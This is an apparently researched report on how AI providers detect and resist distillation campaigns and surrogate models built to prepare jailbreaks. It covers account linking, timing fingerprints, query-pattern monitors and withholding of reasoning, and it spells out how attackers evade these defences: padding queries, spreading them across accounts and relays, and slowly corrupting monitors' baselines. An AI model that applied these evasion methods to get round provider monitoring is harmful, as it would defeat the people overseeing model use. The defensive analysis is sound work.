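1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. The agencies suggest monitoring how heavily customers use their subscriptions, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large company.
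2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and companies that resell API access, because a campaign may be spread across several of them.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

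All of these reports are about copying capabilities, and none describes a surrogate built to prepare jailbreaks. A White House memo reported on by ASIS International does mention jailbreaks, but as a way to distill a model by making it expose proprietary information, not as the purpose of the distillation.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried this attack. A provider can't see an attacker train a surrogate model, and Anthropic defines illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale" effort to extract capabilities, which would exclude a surrogate trained on 52,000 ordinary exchanges.

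The agencies' suggestions also work better against large campaigns than small ones. Fifty accounts sending 100 requests a day each would not resemble a large company's traffic. But if new accounts were capped at 100 requests a day, all 50 would reach the cap at once, which is one of the patterns the agencies recommend watching for. A low cap can help even if it does not stop the collection, because an attacker in a hurry will reach it and become easier to notice, while one who stays well below it will need more time or more accounts.

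### Signals that link accounts

**Payment.** Accounts that pay with the same card probably have the same owner. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. The Alibaba accounts it later described used virtual cards and disposable email addresses, which make a shared owner harder to recognise.

Accounts that connect from the same internet address, or from a small group of rented servers, may have the same operator. Anthropic used such correlations in all three of its February attributions. Address data is less useful when traffic uses residential proxies, which route it through many home connections.

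Requests arrive with metadata, which is technical information besides the prompt itself. Anthropic used it to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and to match Moonshot's accounts with the public profiles of senior staff, but does not say which details it relied on. Outsiders cannot check the attribution without those details, though disclosing them would help the next attacker.

Providers can link accounts that send prompts built from the same template. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. This method works best against campaigns that target a narrow skill. An attacker who trains a surrogate on varied everyday instructions may need no template, and detecting the attacker from the questions alone requires more elaborate monitoring.

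Timing can help a provider link accounts that one program controls, because they may start and stop together or take turns. Anthropic reported synchronised traffic across the DeepSeek accounts, which suggested that their operator was dividing the work among them.

Each of these signals sometimes links accounts that belong to strangers. To use invented rates, suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated accounts matches on some payment detail by coincidence. There are about 5 billion possible pairs, so the provider would find about 500,000 false matches. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 independently matches on a network detail, only about 500 pairs would match on both. The number of innocent matches would be higher in practice, because colleagues and family members often share both a card and a connection.

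Linking accounts also lets a provider act against them as a group. When Anthropic banned accounts individually, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting against the whole group. Even so, after it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

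### Recognising the software behind a campaign

Providers may be able to tell from the timing of requests that accounts share an operator, even when payment and network data don't show it. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studied campaigns in which several copies of a program, called workers, share a larger number of accounts, and software called the dispatcher decides which account sends each request. Khilar's method needs only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished.

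If eight workers share 40 accounts and each waits for an answer before sending its next request, at most eight requests can be in progress at once. When one account goes quiet, another soon becomes active, so the number in progress stays fairly steady. With 40 independent customers, that number would vary much more, because one customer's pause would not lead another to start.

Khilar measures this with the occupancy ratio. If $X_i$ is the number of requests in progress on account $i$, and $N$ is the total for the group, then

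$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. Independent accounts give a ratio of 1. Accounts that take turns give less, because a fall in one account's activity tends to coincide with a rise in another's. If each of the eight workers is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random,

$$R = \frac{1 - 0.8}{1 - 0.8/40} \approx 0.2$$

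so the total fluctuates only a fifth as much as it would for independent customers. Other dispatchers leave other patterns, and Khilar developed a separate test for each of the main ones. A dispatcher that goes through a fixed list, for example, makes accounts that are next to each other on the list busy at overlapping times.

The method is mainly useful for finding the rest of a campaign's accounts after another alarm has identified a few. Khilar tested this on a small model with simulated customers, and then on real traffic from Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models for its users. Nobody knew which Chutes accounts, if any, were part of a campaign, so Khilar added simulated campaigns to three one-hour samples of the traffic. Khilar finalized the detection code before opening the last two samples.

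Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked every other account by how well its timing fitted with theirs. For four common kinds of dispatcher, the AUC (the probability that a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one) was 0.94 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. The method was less accurate for dispatchers that kept using one account for a while, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.81 in the earlier tests.

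Ranking accounts by timing can leave a provider with many innocent accounts to check, even when the AUC is high. In one test with 703 accounts, the AUC for a 40-account campaign was 0.97, but only 72% of the 40 top-ranked accounts belonged to the campaign. Among 100,000 accounts, the same AUC would mean that about 3,000 unrelated accounts ranked above a campaign account, on average. Timing is therefore better for narrowing down a list of suspects than for deciding whom to ban.

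Finding a campaign without any known accounts was harder still. In all three samples of the Chutes traffic, the search missed the simulated campaign. It did find 46 real accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. If a dispatcher had picked accounts at random, their counts would typically have differed from the average by about 14, so these accounts were almost certainly taking turns.

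Khilar could not tell who ran those accounts or whether they were doing anything wrong. A legitimate company that divides its work among several accounts produces the same timing as a campaign. If there are ten such companies for each real campaign, and the provider has not linked their accounts by other means, only one in eleven of the groups found this way would be a campaign.

A provider can also test whether accounts are linked by randomly delaying the end of some answers by a fraction of a second. If the same worker sends its next request from a different account, that request will be late only when the answer before it was delayed. Because the delays are random, the provider can calculate how likely the observed pattern would be by chance. Delaying half of the answers by 150 milliseconds added an average of 76 milliseconds per answer, and Khilar recommends doing this only to accounts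 the provider already suspects.

Attackers who know about these methods can adapt. Khilar found that ranking accounts from a few known ones was the method most vulnerable to them, and that some ways of dividing the work look exactly like ordinary customers' activity. Rate limits helped. When each account could send only three requests a minute and the attacker could run only eight workers, the best way of avoiding detection reduced the attacker's speed to 55–61% of what was possible without evasion. With a looser limit, avoiding detection barely slowed the attacker.

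That loss of speed may not matter to an attacker building a small surrogate. The well-hidden attacker in this test used eight accounts, which together could send at most 24 requests a minute, enough to collect 52,000 answers in about 36 hours.

### Identity checks

If attackers have too many accounts for limits to work well, a provider can try to make each account harder to get. In February 2026, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. It can now also require customers to verify their identity if there are signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. OpenAI also strengthened its sign-up controls after the July campaign.

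Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but someone who builds a surrogate by asking ordinary questions at an ordinary pace from a supported country might never be checked. Verifying every customer would cover this case but would also deter some legitimate customers.

Identity checks, low caps for new accounts and fast bans strengthen one another. Khilar quotes a provider as saying that its classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. An account that can send 15 requests a minute could still collect 1,800 answers in that time, so an attacker would need only 29 accounts for 52,000. With a cap of 100 requests on the first day, the attacker would need 520. If each false identity cost $20, the price would rise from $580 to $10,400. (The identity price is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that the classifiers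 recognise ordinary questions as distillation, which they may not.)

A high price might deter an individual more than a company that plans to save millions on training a model. Identity checks could therefore work better against small surrogates than the reported campaigns suggest. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on how much its checks raise an attacker's costs.

Stolen accounts are a weakness in any such scheme. Anthropic reports that some relay services use stolen API keys belonging to legitimate companies, whose identity the provider may already have verified. A sudden change in an account's volume or location can reveal the theft, but a few extra requests a day may go unnoticed.

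The strictest option is to offer a model only to selected organisations. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which the general public cannot use. Attackers may have found these models too hard to reach, or the public models may have given them what they needed. Restricting access this way also excludes most of the customers a commercial API is meant to serve.

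### Making queries more expensive

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic et al., 2022) proposes that a customer's computer should have to solve a puzzle before the customer can read the model's answer. The puzzles take effort to solve but are easy for the provider to check, and they become harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model. The provider estimates how much the queries reveal using methods from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much information an answer gives away. In the paper's tests on classifiers, the puzzles increased the computation needed to copy a model by up to 100 times, while ordinary users needed at most twice as much computation as before.

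Attackers and ordinary users differed in their queries, so someone who builds a surrogate from everyday instructions may look like an ordinary user. Even much harder puzzles might not stop them. A one-second puzzle on each of 52,000 queries would add about 14 hours of work for one processor. 100-second puzzles would add 60 days, but a machine with 64 processors could finish them in less than a day. The same puzzles would be much harder on customers with phones or slow computers.

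Another proposal is to charge for requests that a safeguard blocks. This would affect only the final stage of the attack, where using a surrogate already means fewer failures. Even ten attempts would cost almost nothing at an ordinary price per request. The charge would have to be very high to deter anyone, and customers whose harmless requests the safeguard wrongly blocked would pay it too.

Counting blocked requests towards a separate limit would probably work better. Suppose the provider suspends an account after five blocked requests, and each jailbreak independently has a 10% chance of success. An attacker with one account then has about a 41% chance of succeeding before suspension, or 23% if each jailbreak has a 5% chance. With 50 unlinked accounts, the attacker is almost certain to succeed either way, so this limit also depends on the provider linking accounts.

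### Resellers, cloud partners and bought conversations

Some requests reach the provider through other businesses, which makes it hard to know who sent them. Relay services known as transfer stations pool many accounts and sell access to them under their own keys. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru found more than 80,000 such servers. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so blocking a few hosts would achieve little. Team Cymru could not read the traffic, so it could not tell how much of it was distillation.

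Even perfect account linking can fail to identify an attacker who uses a relay. It may show that 500 accounts belong to one relay, but not that one of the relay's thousand customers is collecting answers for a surrogate. The provider can limit or ban the whole relay, but this also affects the other customers, and the attacker can move to another relay. In February, Anthropic described a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

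Cloud companies cause a similar problem when they sell access to the same models through their own platforms, with separate accounts and billing. An attacker who uses three platforms that don't share data gets three allowances, so a group cap that would have made the collection take 520 days makes it take only 173. The US agencies also describe campaigns that automatically switch to another platform when one blocks them. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has worked with outside providers to shut down accounts and plans to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own services.

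Rate limits and account linking don't help if the attacker buys answers that other people have already received. Anthropic says that some relay operators save and sell their customers' conversations, and that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts for distillation. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), this is especially hard to prevent because the original users were legitimate.

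Bought conversations may be more useful for training a surrogate than for copying capabilities. A company that wants a better programming model needs many difficult programming tasks, which it may have to commission itself. A surrogate can learn from everyday instructions, which are common in ordinary chat logs. Nobody has shown that a surrogate trained on such logs would make jailbreaks transfer equally well, but an attacker could try it without querying the provider while collecting data. Some logs are free. WildChat, the public collection that Khilar used to study ordinary users, contains conversations with OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024.

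## Monitoring query patterns across accounts

If an attacker uses separate cards, networks and devices for each account, a provider may have no data that links the accounts, but it still sees every question sent from them. A query-only monitor uses only those questions to look for campaigns. In published tests, these monitors often caught campaigns that collected answers on one subject, such as mathematics, but almost always missed campaigns that asked varied everyday questions, the kind Angell and colleagues used to train their surrogates.

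### Watching one account at a time

Early monitors analyzed each customer's queries separately. *PRADA* (2018), by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, describes one for image classifiers. For each new image, the monitor finds the most similar earlier image from the same customer that the classifier put in the same category, and records the distance between the two. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. Copying attacks of the time altered real images by controlled amounts, so certain distances recurred often. Once the monitor has more than 100 distances for a customer, it raises an alarm if they deviate too far from a bell curve.

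In its original tests, PRADA detected every attack without a false alarm. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA works well against attackers looking for inputs that fool the classifier, but not against those who copy the classifier's general abilities using ordinary images. PRADA detects altered images, but a language-model surrogate meant for preparing attacks can still learn from unaltered everyday instructions. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tried PRADA on text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it raised alarms for 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than guessing.

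Spreading queries over many accounts defeats this kind of test even when the queries are unusual. If 520 accounts send 100 queries each, they collect 52,000 answers before PRADA has enough data to test any one account. Lowering the minimum number of queries needed for a test would help little, because a few queries provide little evidence about who sent them.

### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

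A provider can instead ignore who sent each query and check whether the traffic as a whole has changed. Liu and colleagues take a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, and convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then compare the window with past queries from ordinary users, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

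$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

$k$ is the similarity of two queries, a bar means an average over many pairs, $x$ and $x'$ are queries from the window, and $y$ and $y'$ are queries from the reference set. If the window and the reference set contain the same mix of questions, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If many of the window's queries are about one subject, the average similarity might be 0.5 within the window, but 0.3 within the reference set and 0.3 between the two. The result would be 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2.

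The provider can set the alarm threshold without examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of benign batches and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. An incoming window triggers an alarm if its average result against 20 reference batches exceeds the threshold.

They tried this on 14 combinations of attack queries and ordinary queries. The test flagged every window in which the attacker sent at least a quarter of the queries, 93.7% of those with a 10% share and 59.0% of those with a 5% share. It also flagged 0.3% of benign windows. Detection at a 5% share required large windows. In a further experiment on five of the combinations, the detection rate at that share was 74.4% with 1,500 queries per window but only 1.2% with 100.

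Most of the combinations pair one type of attack text, such as queries derived from Wikipedia, with one type of ordinary text, such as film reviews. A real provider's task is harder because commercial traffic is more varied and changes from week to week. When Khilar ran the same test on real chat logs, a threshold meant to cause false alarms in 1% of weeks caused them in 11.6%.

### Looking for accounts that move together

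Khilar's own monitor tracks which account sent each query and searches for groups of accounts that share unusual interests. The data came from WildChat, and Khilar treated each anonymised internet address as an account. Khilar developed the monitor on about one million messages from 56 weeks, then finalised every detail of the design and tested it once on messages from 17 later weeks.

For each test, Khilar replaced 50 real accounts with a simulated campaign of 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week. The monitor then went through five steps:

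1. Summarise each account. The monitor converts the account's queries into embeddings and combines them into a fingerprint of the topics the account keeps returning to.
2. Allow for what is normal. It compares each fingerprint with all traffic from the previous four weeks, so that an account doesn't stand out merely for asking about a popular topic.
3. Pick a group. It compares every account with every other and selects the accounts that contribute most to the strongest shared departure from normal.
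4. Score the group. The score is high if the group's queries concentrate on a broad subject without being near-copies of each other.
5. Compare the score with history. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of the scores from past weeks.

Khilar chose the two-scale score used in step 4 on the theory that ordinary groups often send near-copies while distillers remove duplicates. Later tests contradicted this theory, since filling a campaign with exact repeats lowered detection only from 79% to 73%. The score's main advantage was instead that a threshold set on past weeks stayed accurate in later ones.

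In step 3, each account's difference from normal can be pictured as an arrow. A student who asks only about chemistry has a long arrow, while a campaign account that mixes mathematics problems with ordinary questions (known as padding) has a short one. The original method gives long arrows more weight, so it may select the student and a few other enthusiasts instead of the campaign accounts. Khilar's improved method, hollowed selection, makes every arrow the same length and compares only their directions, so fifty campaign accounts whose arrows all point towards mathematics stand out. A third method, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

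### Why ordinary users limit what a monitor can detect

Ordinary users also form groups with shared interests. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. Khilar calls this benign coordination. A monitor can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most coordinated-looking group of ordinary users that week.

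In the worst case, a group of ordinary users sends exactly the kinds of queries the campaign would send. Suppose this happens in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, and let $P$ be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when the campaign is present. A query-only monitor can't tell the two groups apart, so it also raises an alarm with probability $P$ when the ordinary group is present. Those weeks alone produce a false alarm rate of $\pi P$. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, then

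$$P \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

For example, if such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign in at most 0.01/0.2 = 5% of weeks. A better algorithm can't raise this limit, so the provider has to accept more false alarms or use other information, such as payment data.

If the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary users, the provider can detect it by accumulating evidence. The best possible test takes about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ weeks on average, where $D$ measures how much evidence one week provides. With $\alpha$ at 1% and $D$ at 0.5, that is about nine weeks. A campaign that resembles ordinary users more closely, with a $D$ of 0.25, takes about 18. (The formula assumes that the campaign continues throughout and that the weeks are independent.)

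Khilar also calculated how many useful answers an attacker could collect without detection. The campaign that is hardest to detect sends real users' questions, with slightly more than the usual share on the subject the attacker wants. If a fraction $p$ of ordinary queries are on that subject and the campaign sends $n$ queries in total, the number of extra useful queries it can add is about

$$m = \sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\,\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

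In WildChat, 1.48% of queries were mathematics questions of the kind Khilar's attacker wanted. Over 12 weeks at 1,640 queries a week, $n$ is 19,680, and the formula gives about 51 extra useful queries. Ordinary traffic of the same size would include about 291 useful queries, so the attacker gets about 342 in total. The number of extra queries grows with the square root of $n$, so an attacker who wants twice as many must send four times as many queries overall. The formula assumes an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch.

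This limit is severe for an attacker who wants something rare, but it hardly restricts one who can learn from ordinary questions. If 90% of ordinary queries were useful for training a surrogate, 19,680 of them would include about 17,700 useful ones, even with no extra queries added.

### Which campaigns the monitors caught

The table gives the share of weeks in which each test detected each type of campaign during development. Khilar counted a detection only if the alarm went off with the campaign present and did not go off without it.

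| Campaign | Two-scale test | Test by Liu and colleagues | Per-account test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 93% | 60% | 1% or less |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 32% | 0% |
| Varied everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Real users' questions on a narrow topic | 12% | 27% | 0% |
| Real users' questions chosen at random | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| False alarms | 0.7% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

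Queries from the Alpaca collection went almost entirely unnoticed when spread over 50 accounts. This result is the most important one for attacks prepared on surrogates, because Angell and colleagues trained their surrogates on answers to prompts from the same collection.

Khilar reports no result for hollowed selection on Alpaca. It might do better there, because a language model generated the Alpaca instructions and their style may differ from that of real users. But hollowed selection works only if the accounts differ from normal in the same direction, and it never caught the campaigns made of random real questions. A faster campaign would also give a monitor more than 1,640 queries a week to analyze.

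Khilar ran three versions of the final test on the 17 later weeks. One used a different program to compute the embeddings, and another included less active accounts. Where their results differed, the table gives the range.

| Campaign | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 86–90% | 100% | 97–100% |
| Half mathematics, half real users' questions | 0% | 50–96% | 0% |
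| Real users' questions, with extra mathematics | 0% | 3–4% | 0% |
| False alarms | 1.0–1.8% | 0.3–1.9% | 0–2.5% |

Padding prevented two of the three methods from detecting the campaign, but hollowed selection still detected it in at least half of the weeks. Multi-outlier selection failed because a campaign has to score higher than every one of up to 20 groups of ordinary users, which raises the threshold. The intended false alarm rate was 1%, but a provider should allow for about twice the rate it aims for.

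Results from a single test on fresh data are more trustworthy than results from weeks that guided the design. Khilar also wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed. Even so, 17 weeks is a small sample, and one unusual week changes a detection rate by about six percentage points.

The monitors respond to any group of accounts with an unusual shared interest, whatever its purpose. When Khilar simulated a customer testing the model on a school mathematics benchmark from ten accounts, hollowed selection raised an alarm every time in the main version of the final test. With three accounts, it raised an alarm 34% of the time. A company that evaluates a model before buying it can therefore be mistaken for a distiller.

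An alarm also identifies only part of a campaign. The two-scale test flagged 12–31% of the campaign's accounts, and 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign.

### What staying hidden costs an attacker

To measure how much an attacker loses by avoiding detection, Khilar trained a small model with 360 million parameters on 3,000 questions and answers from each campaign. Before this training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the undisguised mathematics campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4 points, so avoiding detection reduced the gain by at least 58%.

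That figure is uncertain even for copying capabilities. The test had 400 problems, so 4.4 points is only about 18 more correct answers, and the answers used for training came from existing datasets and logs instead of a live target. The difference also disappeared when the student already had the skill. A 500-million-parameter model from another family gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions, and as much when half of them were replaced with ordinary questions.

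The 58% figure doesn't apply to an attacker who is building a surrogate. Hiding wasted queries because ordinary questions taught the student no mathematics, so the student learned about as much from a campaign that was half padding as from an undisguised one half its size. But everyday instructions were enough to make Angell and colleagues' surrogates more like their targets. Questions that look ordinary may therefore be as useful as any others for building a surrogate, and an attacker could hide while wasting almost no queries.

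Nobody has measured how much hiding a query campaign reduces a surrogate's usefulness for preparing jailbreaks. A researcher could train one surrogate on data from a hidden campaign and another on data from an open one, prepare jailbreaks on both, and compare how often they work on the target.

Papernot and colleagues found that transfer depends little on a copy's accuracy, and *PRADA* reports a similar result. It describes copying a road-sign classifier with about 110,000 queries, generated in several ways. One copy agreed with the original on 62.5% of test images, and another on only 47.6%. The researchers then altered images to make the original mistake a sign for a particular other sign. Alterations prepared on the less accurate copy worked 84.8% of the time, against 27.5% for the more accurate one. A provider that measured only agreement would therefore think a defence worked if it pushed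 attackers from the first way of generating queries to the second, even though it would have tripled their success rate.

### From test data to a provider's own traffic

Khilar's campaigns made up 14–50% of the accounts in each window. When campaigns made up 2.5% or less of accounts, Khilar found no detector with both an acceptable false alarm rate and a useful detection rate. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%.

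The main problem in larger populations was finding the right group of accounts. Khilar created populations of up to 10,000 accounts by combining data from different weeks. When the monitor scored the 50 campaign accounts directly, their score always exceeded the threshold, even when they made up only 0.5% of the population. But when the monitor had to select a group, it usually selected ordinary users. Multi-outlier selection found over 90% of unpadded campaigns, but only with thresholds that Khilar set in hindsight. With thresholds a provider could have set, the best version had a 5% false alarm rate.

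Monitoring is much more useful when other data has already exposed part of a campaign. In one test, Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and recovered 96–100% of the full set by adding the accounts with the most similar interests. This test also used hindsight, including knowledge of the campaign's size. The campaign was about mathematics, and accounts that ask varied everyday questions have less in common to search for.

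A provider might also raise the campaign's share of monitored accounts by monitoring only accounts that look suspicious for another reason. If 500 accounts out of 100,000 share some risk signal, and 40 of the campaign's 50 accounts are among them, the share rises from 0.05% to 8%. Nobody has published a test of this, and the signal might just as easily flag legitimate companies that coordinate their accounts.

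**Corrupted reference data.** Monitors use past traffic as their baseline, so a campaign that builds up slowly can become part of that baseline. When this happened, hollowed selection's detection rate for an undisguised mathematics campaign fell from 98% to 32%, and the rates for the other two methods fell to 2% or less with thresholds based on the full history. The threshold is set by the top 1% of past scores, so a campaign needs to affect only slightly more than 1% of all past scores to raise it.

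Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness. When attack queries made up 1% of their reference data, the detection rate for traffic containing 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference data, that data no longer resembled normal traffic, and the test wrongly flagged 62.7% of benign windows.

**Relayed requests.** A relay service has an unlimited supply of natural queries. If each of its accounts behaves like an ordinary user, the $\alpha/\pi$ limit applies, and there may be no query-only monitor that can tell these accounts from ordinary ones. However, an account that mixes several people's conversations might look less coherent than a single user's. Khilar did not simulate relays, so nobody knows how much this would help detection.

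API traffic probably contains more benign coordination than the chatbot conversations in WildChat, because API customers use templates and run automated tests. That would make campaigns harder to detect. Khilar measured benign coordination by comparing the strongest shared pattern among accounts with the strongest one after shuffling queries between accounts. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the development weeks and 2.22 times as strong in the later weeks. Since the ratio changed so much within one service, a provider can't assume that its own traffic will match either figure.

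Providers may have better detectors than the published ones. According to Khilar, Anthropic says its distillation classifiers have a false positive rate below 0.1%. But the company has not explained how they work, and they may miss distillation that uses everyday questions.

### What simulated traffic can show

Providers don't publish records of attacks on their services, so Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, simulated a provider with ordinary customers, attackers and investigators. Lee trained a detector that combines many small decision trees to classify each user session as benign or as one of eight kinds of attack. The detector used data such as shared internet addresses as well as queries.

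Lee measured performance with the AUPRC, which is 1 if the detector ranks every malicious session above every benign one. Random ranking would score a few hundredths here because few sessions were malicious. The detector scored 0.993 when judged against the simulation's true record of who was attacking, but 0.313 when judged against the incomplete and sometimes mistaken labels a real investigation team might have.

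Missing labels explain much of the gap. The simulated investigators identified only 10% of distillation sessions, typically after about 90 days. If the detector correctly flagged 100 such sessions and the investigators had identified ten, the other 90 would count as false alarms. A provider with incomplete records could therefore reject a good detector. Simulation is a good way to reveal this mistake because the researcher knows the true label of every session.

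Providers can also use simulation to compare ways of acting on the same predictions. About 98% of sessions were benign, so always choosing the most likely category meant almost never choosing distillation. Lee got much better results by setting a separate threshold for each attack type and choosing "benign" only when the detector gave it a probability near 1. For distillation, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0 to 0.65.

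A provider can infer very little from the 0.993 about how many real attackers it would catch. Lee designed the simulated distillers to cover a subject systematically with regular, repetitive queries, and the trained detector relied heavily on request volume and subject coverage. Lee acknowledges that the detector may partly have learned the assumptions built into the simulator. Someone building a surrogate from a modest number of varied questions would violate several of those assumptions.

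### Setting up a monitor

1. **Measure benign coordination.** Khilar has published a script that needs only query embeddings, account identifiers and dates. The more coordinated ordinary customers already are, the more campaigns a monitor will miss.

2. **Protect the reference data.** The provider should keep a fixed copy from a period it has checked, alongside one that it updates, and investigate if their thresholds drift apart. A fixed copy is only a partial remedy. In one of Khilar's development tests, it raised detection of a slowly growing campaign from 12% to 44%, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%.

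3. **Set thresholds using whole past weeks.** Shuffling queries or accounts to simulate normal traffic destroys benign coordination, so the resulting thresholds cause far too many false alarms.

4. **Insert test campaigns into recorded traffic.** These should include varied everyday instructions as well as questions on one subject, and should make up a realistic share of accounts. A provider that tests only mathematics campaigns won't learn whether it can detect someone building a surrogate.

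5. **Run hollowed selection on the whole monitored population, with multi-outlier selection as a second check.** Dividing accounts into small random batches separates the members of a campaign. When Khilar put one campaign account in each batch, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

6. **Accumulate evidence over several weeks.** With a separate test each week, about a quarter of Khilar's 16-week runs without a campaign produced a false alarm. A cumulative test can keep the chance of ever raising one at 1%, but it took about three weeks to detect even an obvious campaign. At 1,640 queries a week, the attacker would have about 4,900 answers by then.

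7. **Combine the results with account linking.** Payment, network or timing data may expose a few accounts whose queries lead to others, and a group found through its queries may turn out to share a card or a server.

8. **Ask people to review each flagged group before restricting it.** Reviewers should expect to find customers who are evaluating the model among the suspects.

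## Changing or withholding what the API returns

Query-only monitors almost always miss campaigns of varied everyday questions, so a provider should assume that some attackers will get the answers they ask for. The provider can still try to make those answers less useful as training data. Withholding extra information, such as token probabilities and reasoning, has little effect on most customers, but changing the answers themselves usually makes them worse for honest customers too. The published tests of these measures examine attempts to copy a model's capability, and many of the measures look weaker against an attacker who only wants a surrogate.

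### Token probabilities

After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 93% and "Sydney" 5%, then pick a word at random according to those probabilities. The finished text contains only the word it picked. The probabilities also show which wrong answer is most likely, so a student model trained on them learns the teacher model's second choices as well as its first.

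If the API withholds token probabilities, an attacker has to estimate them by asking the same question many times. If a token's true probability is $p$, an estimate from $n$ answers has a typical error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Measuring the 5% for "Sydney" to within about one percentage point takes around 475 answers instead of one.

Early APIs commonly returned these probabilities, but Libon and colleagues note that many providers restricted them because of the risk of extraction. Researchers demonstrated that risk in 2024 by stealing part of a production model. The restriction doesn't affect customers who only read the text, but it removes a convenient check for those who use the probabilities to judge how reliable an answer is.

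The restriction may make a surrogate less faithful, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building one. Angell and colleagues trained their student models on written answers, which every API has to return.

### Hidden reasoning

Protected reasoning, which providers hide or summarise, is especially valuable for copying a capability because it contains steps that the answer leaves out. For example, the answer to a hard programming problem may be ten lines of code, while the reasoning shows which approaches failed and why.

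Hiding a model's reasoning is complicated because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's API returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with each new message. The customer can't read the blocks but the model can, so an attacker may try to make the model reveal their contents. In August 2026, outside researchers disclosed ways of recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Tom's Hardware reports that the attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the findings.

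In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a test with automated attackers that adapted to the model's defences. Their average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

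If those rates applied to each attempt, collecting 52,000 pieces of earlier reasoning would take about 96,000 attempts on the older model and 26 million on the newer one. An attacker would also have to avoid being banned while making them. Because the model and its safeguards both changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement another provider could get by adding the same safeguards to an existing model.

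OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes several measures that OpenAI combines to protect its models' internal reasoning. OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still giving ordinary explanations. Separate classifiers check requests and outputs, including data the model passes to other software. The API also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if someone rewrites an earlier message. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the newer models' reasoning.

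**How much hiding reasoning slows a copier.** OpenAI also trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what customers normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with tools. After this first stage of training, the version trained on the exact reasoning usually scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

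OpenAI then gave both versions some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. OKDIARIO reports that the version with the exact reasoning then did better only when the students could use the most computation tested, and that the other version did better when they had less. Hiding reasoning therefore seems to slow the copying of this capability, but a student can still learn a great deal from the visible outputs.

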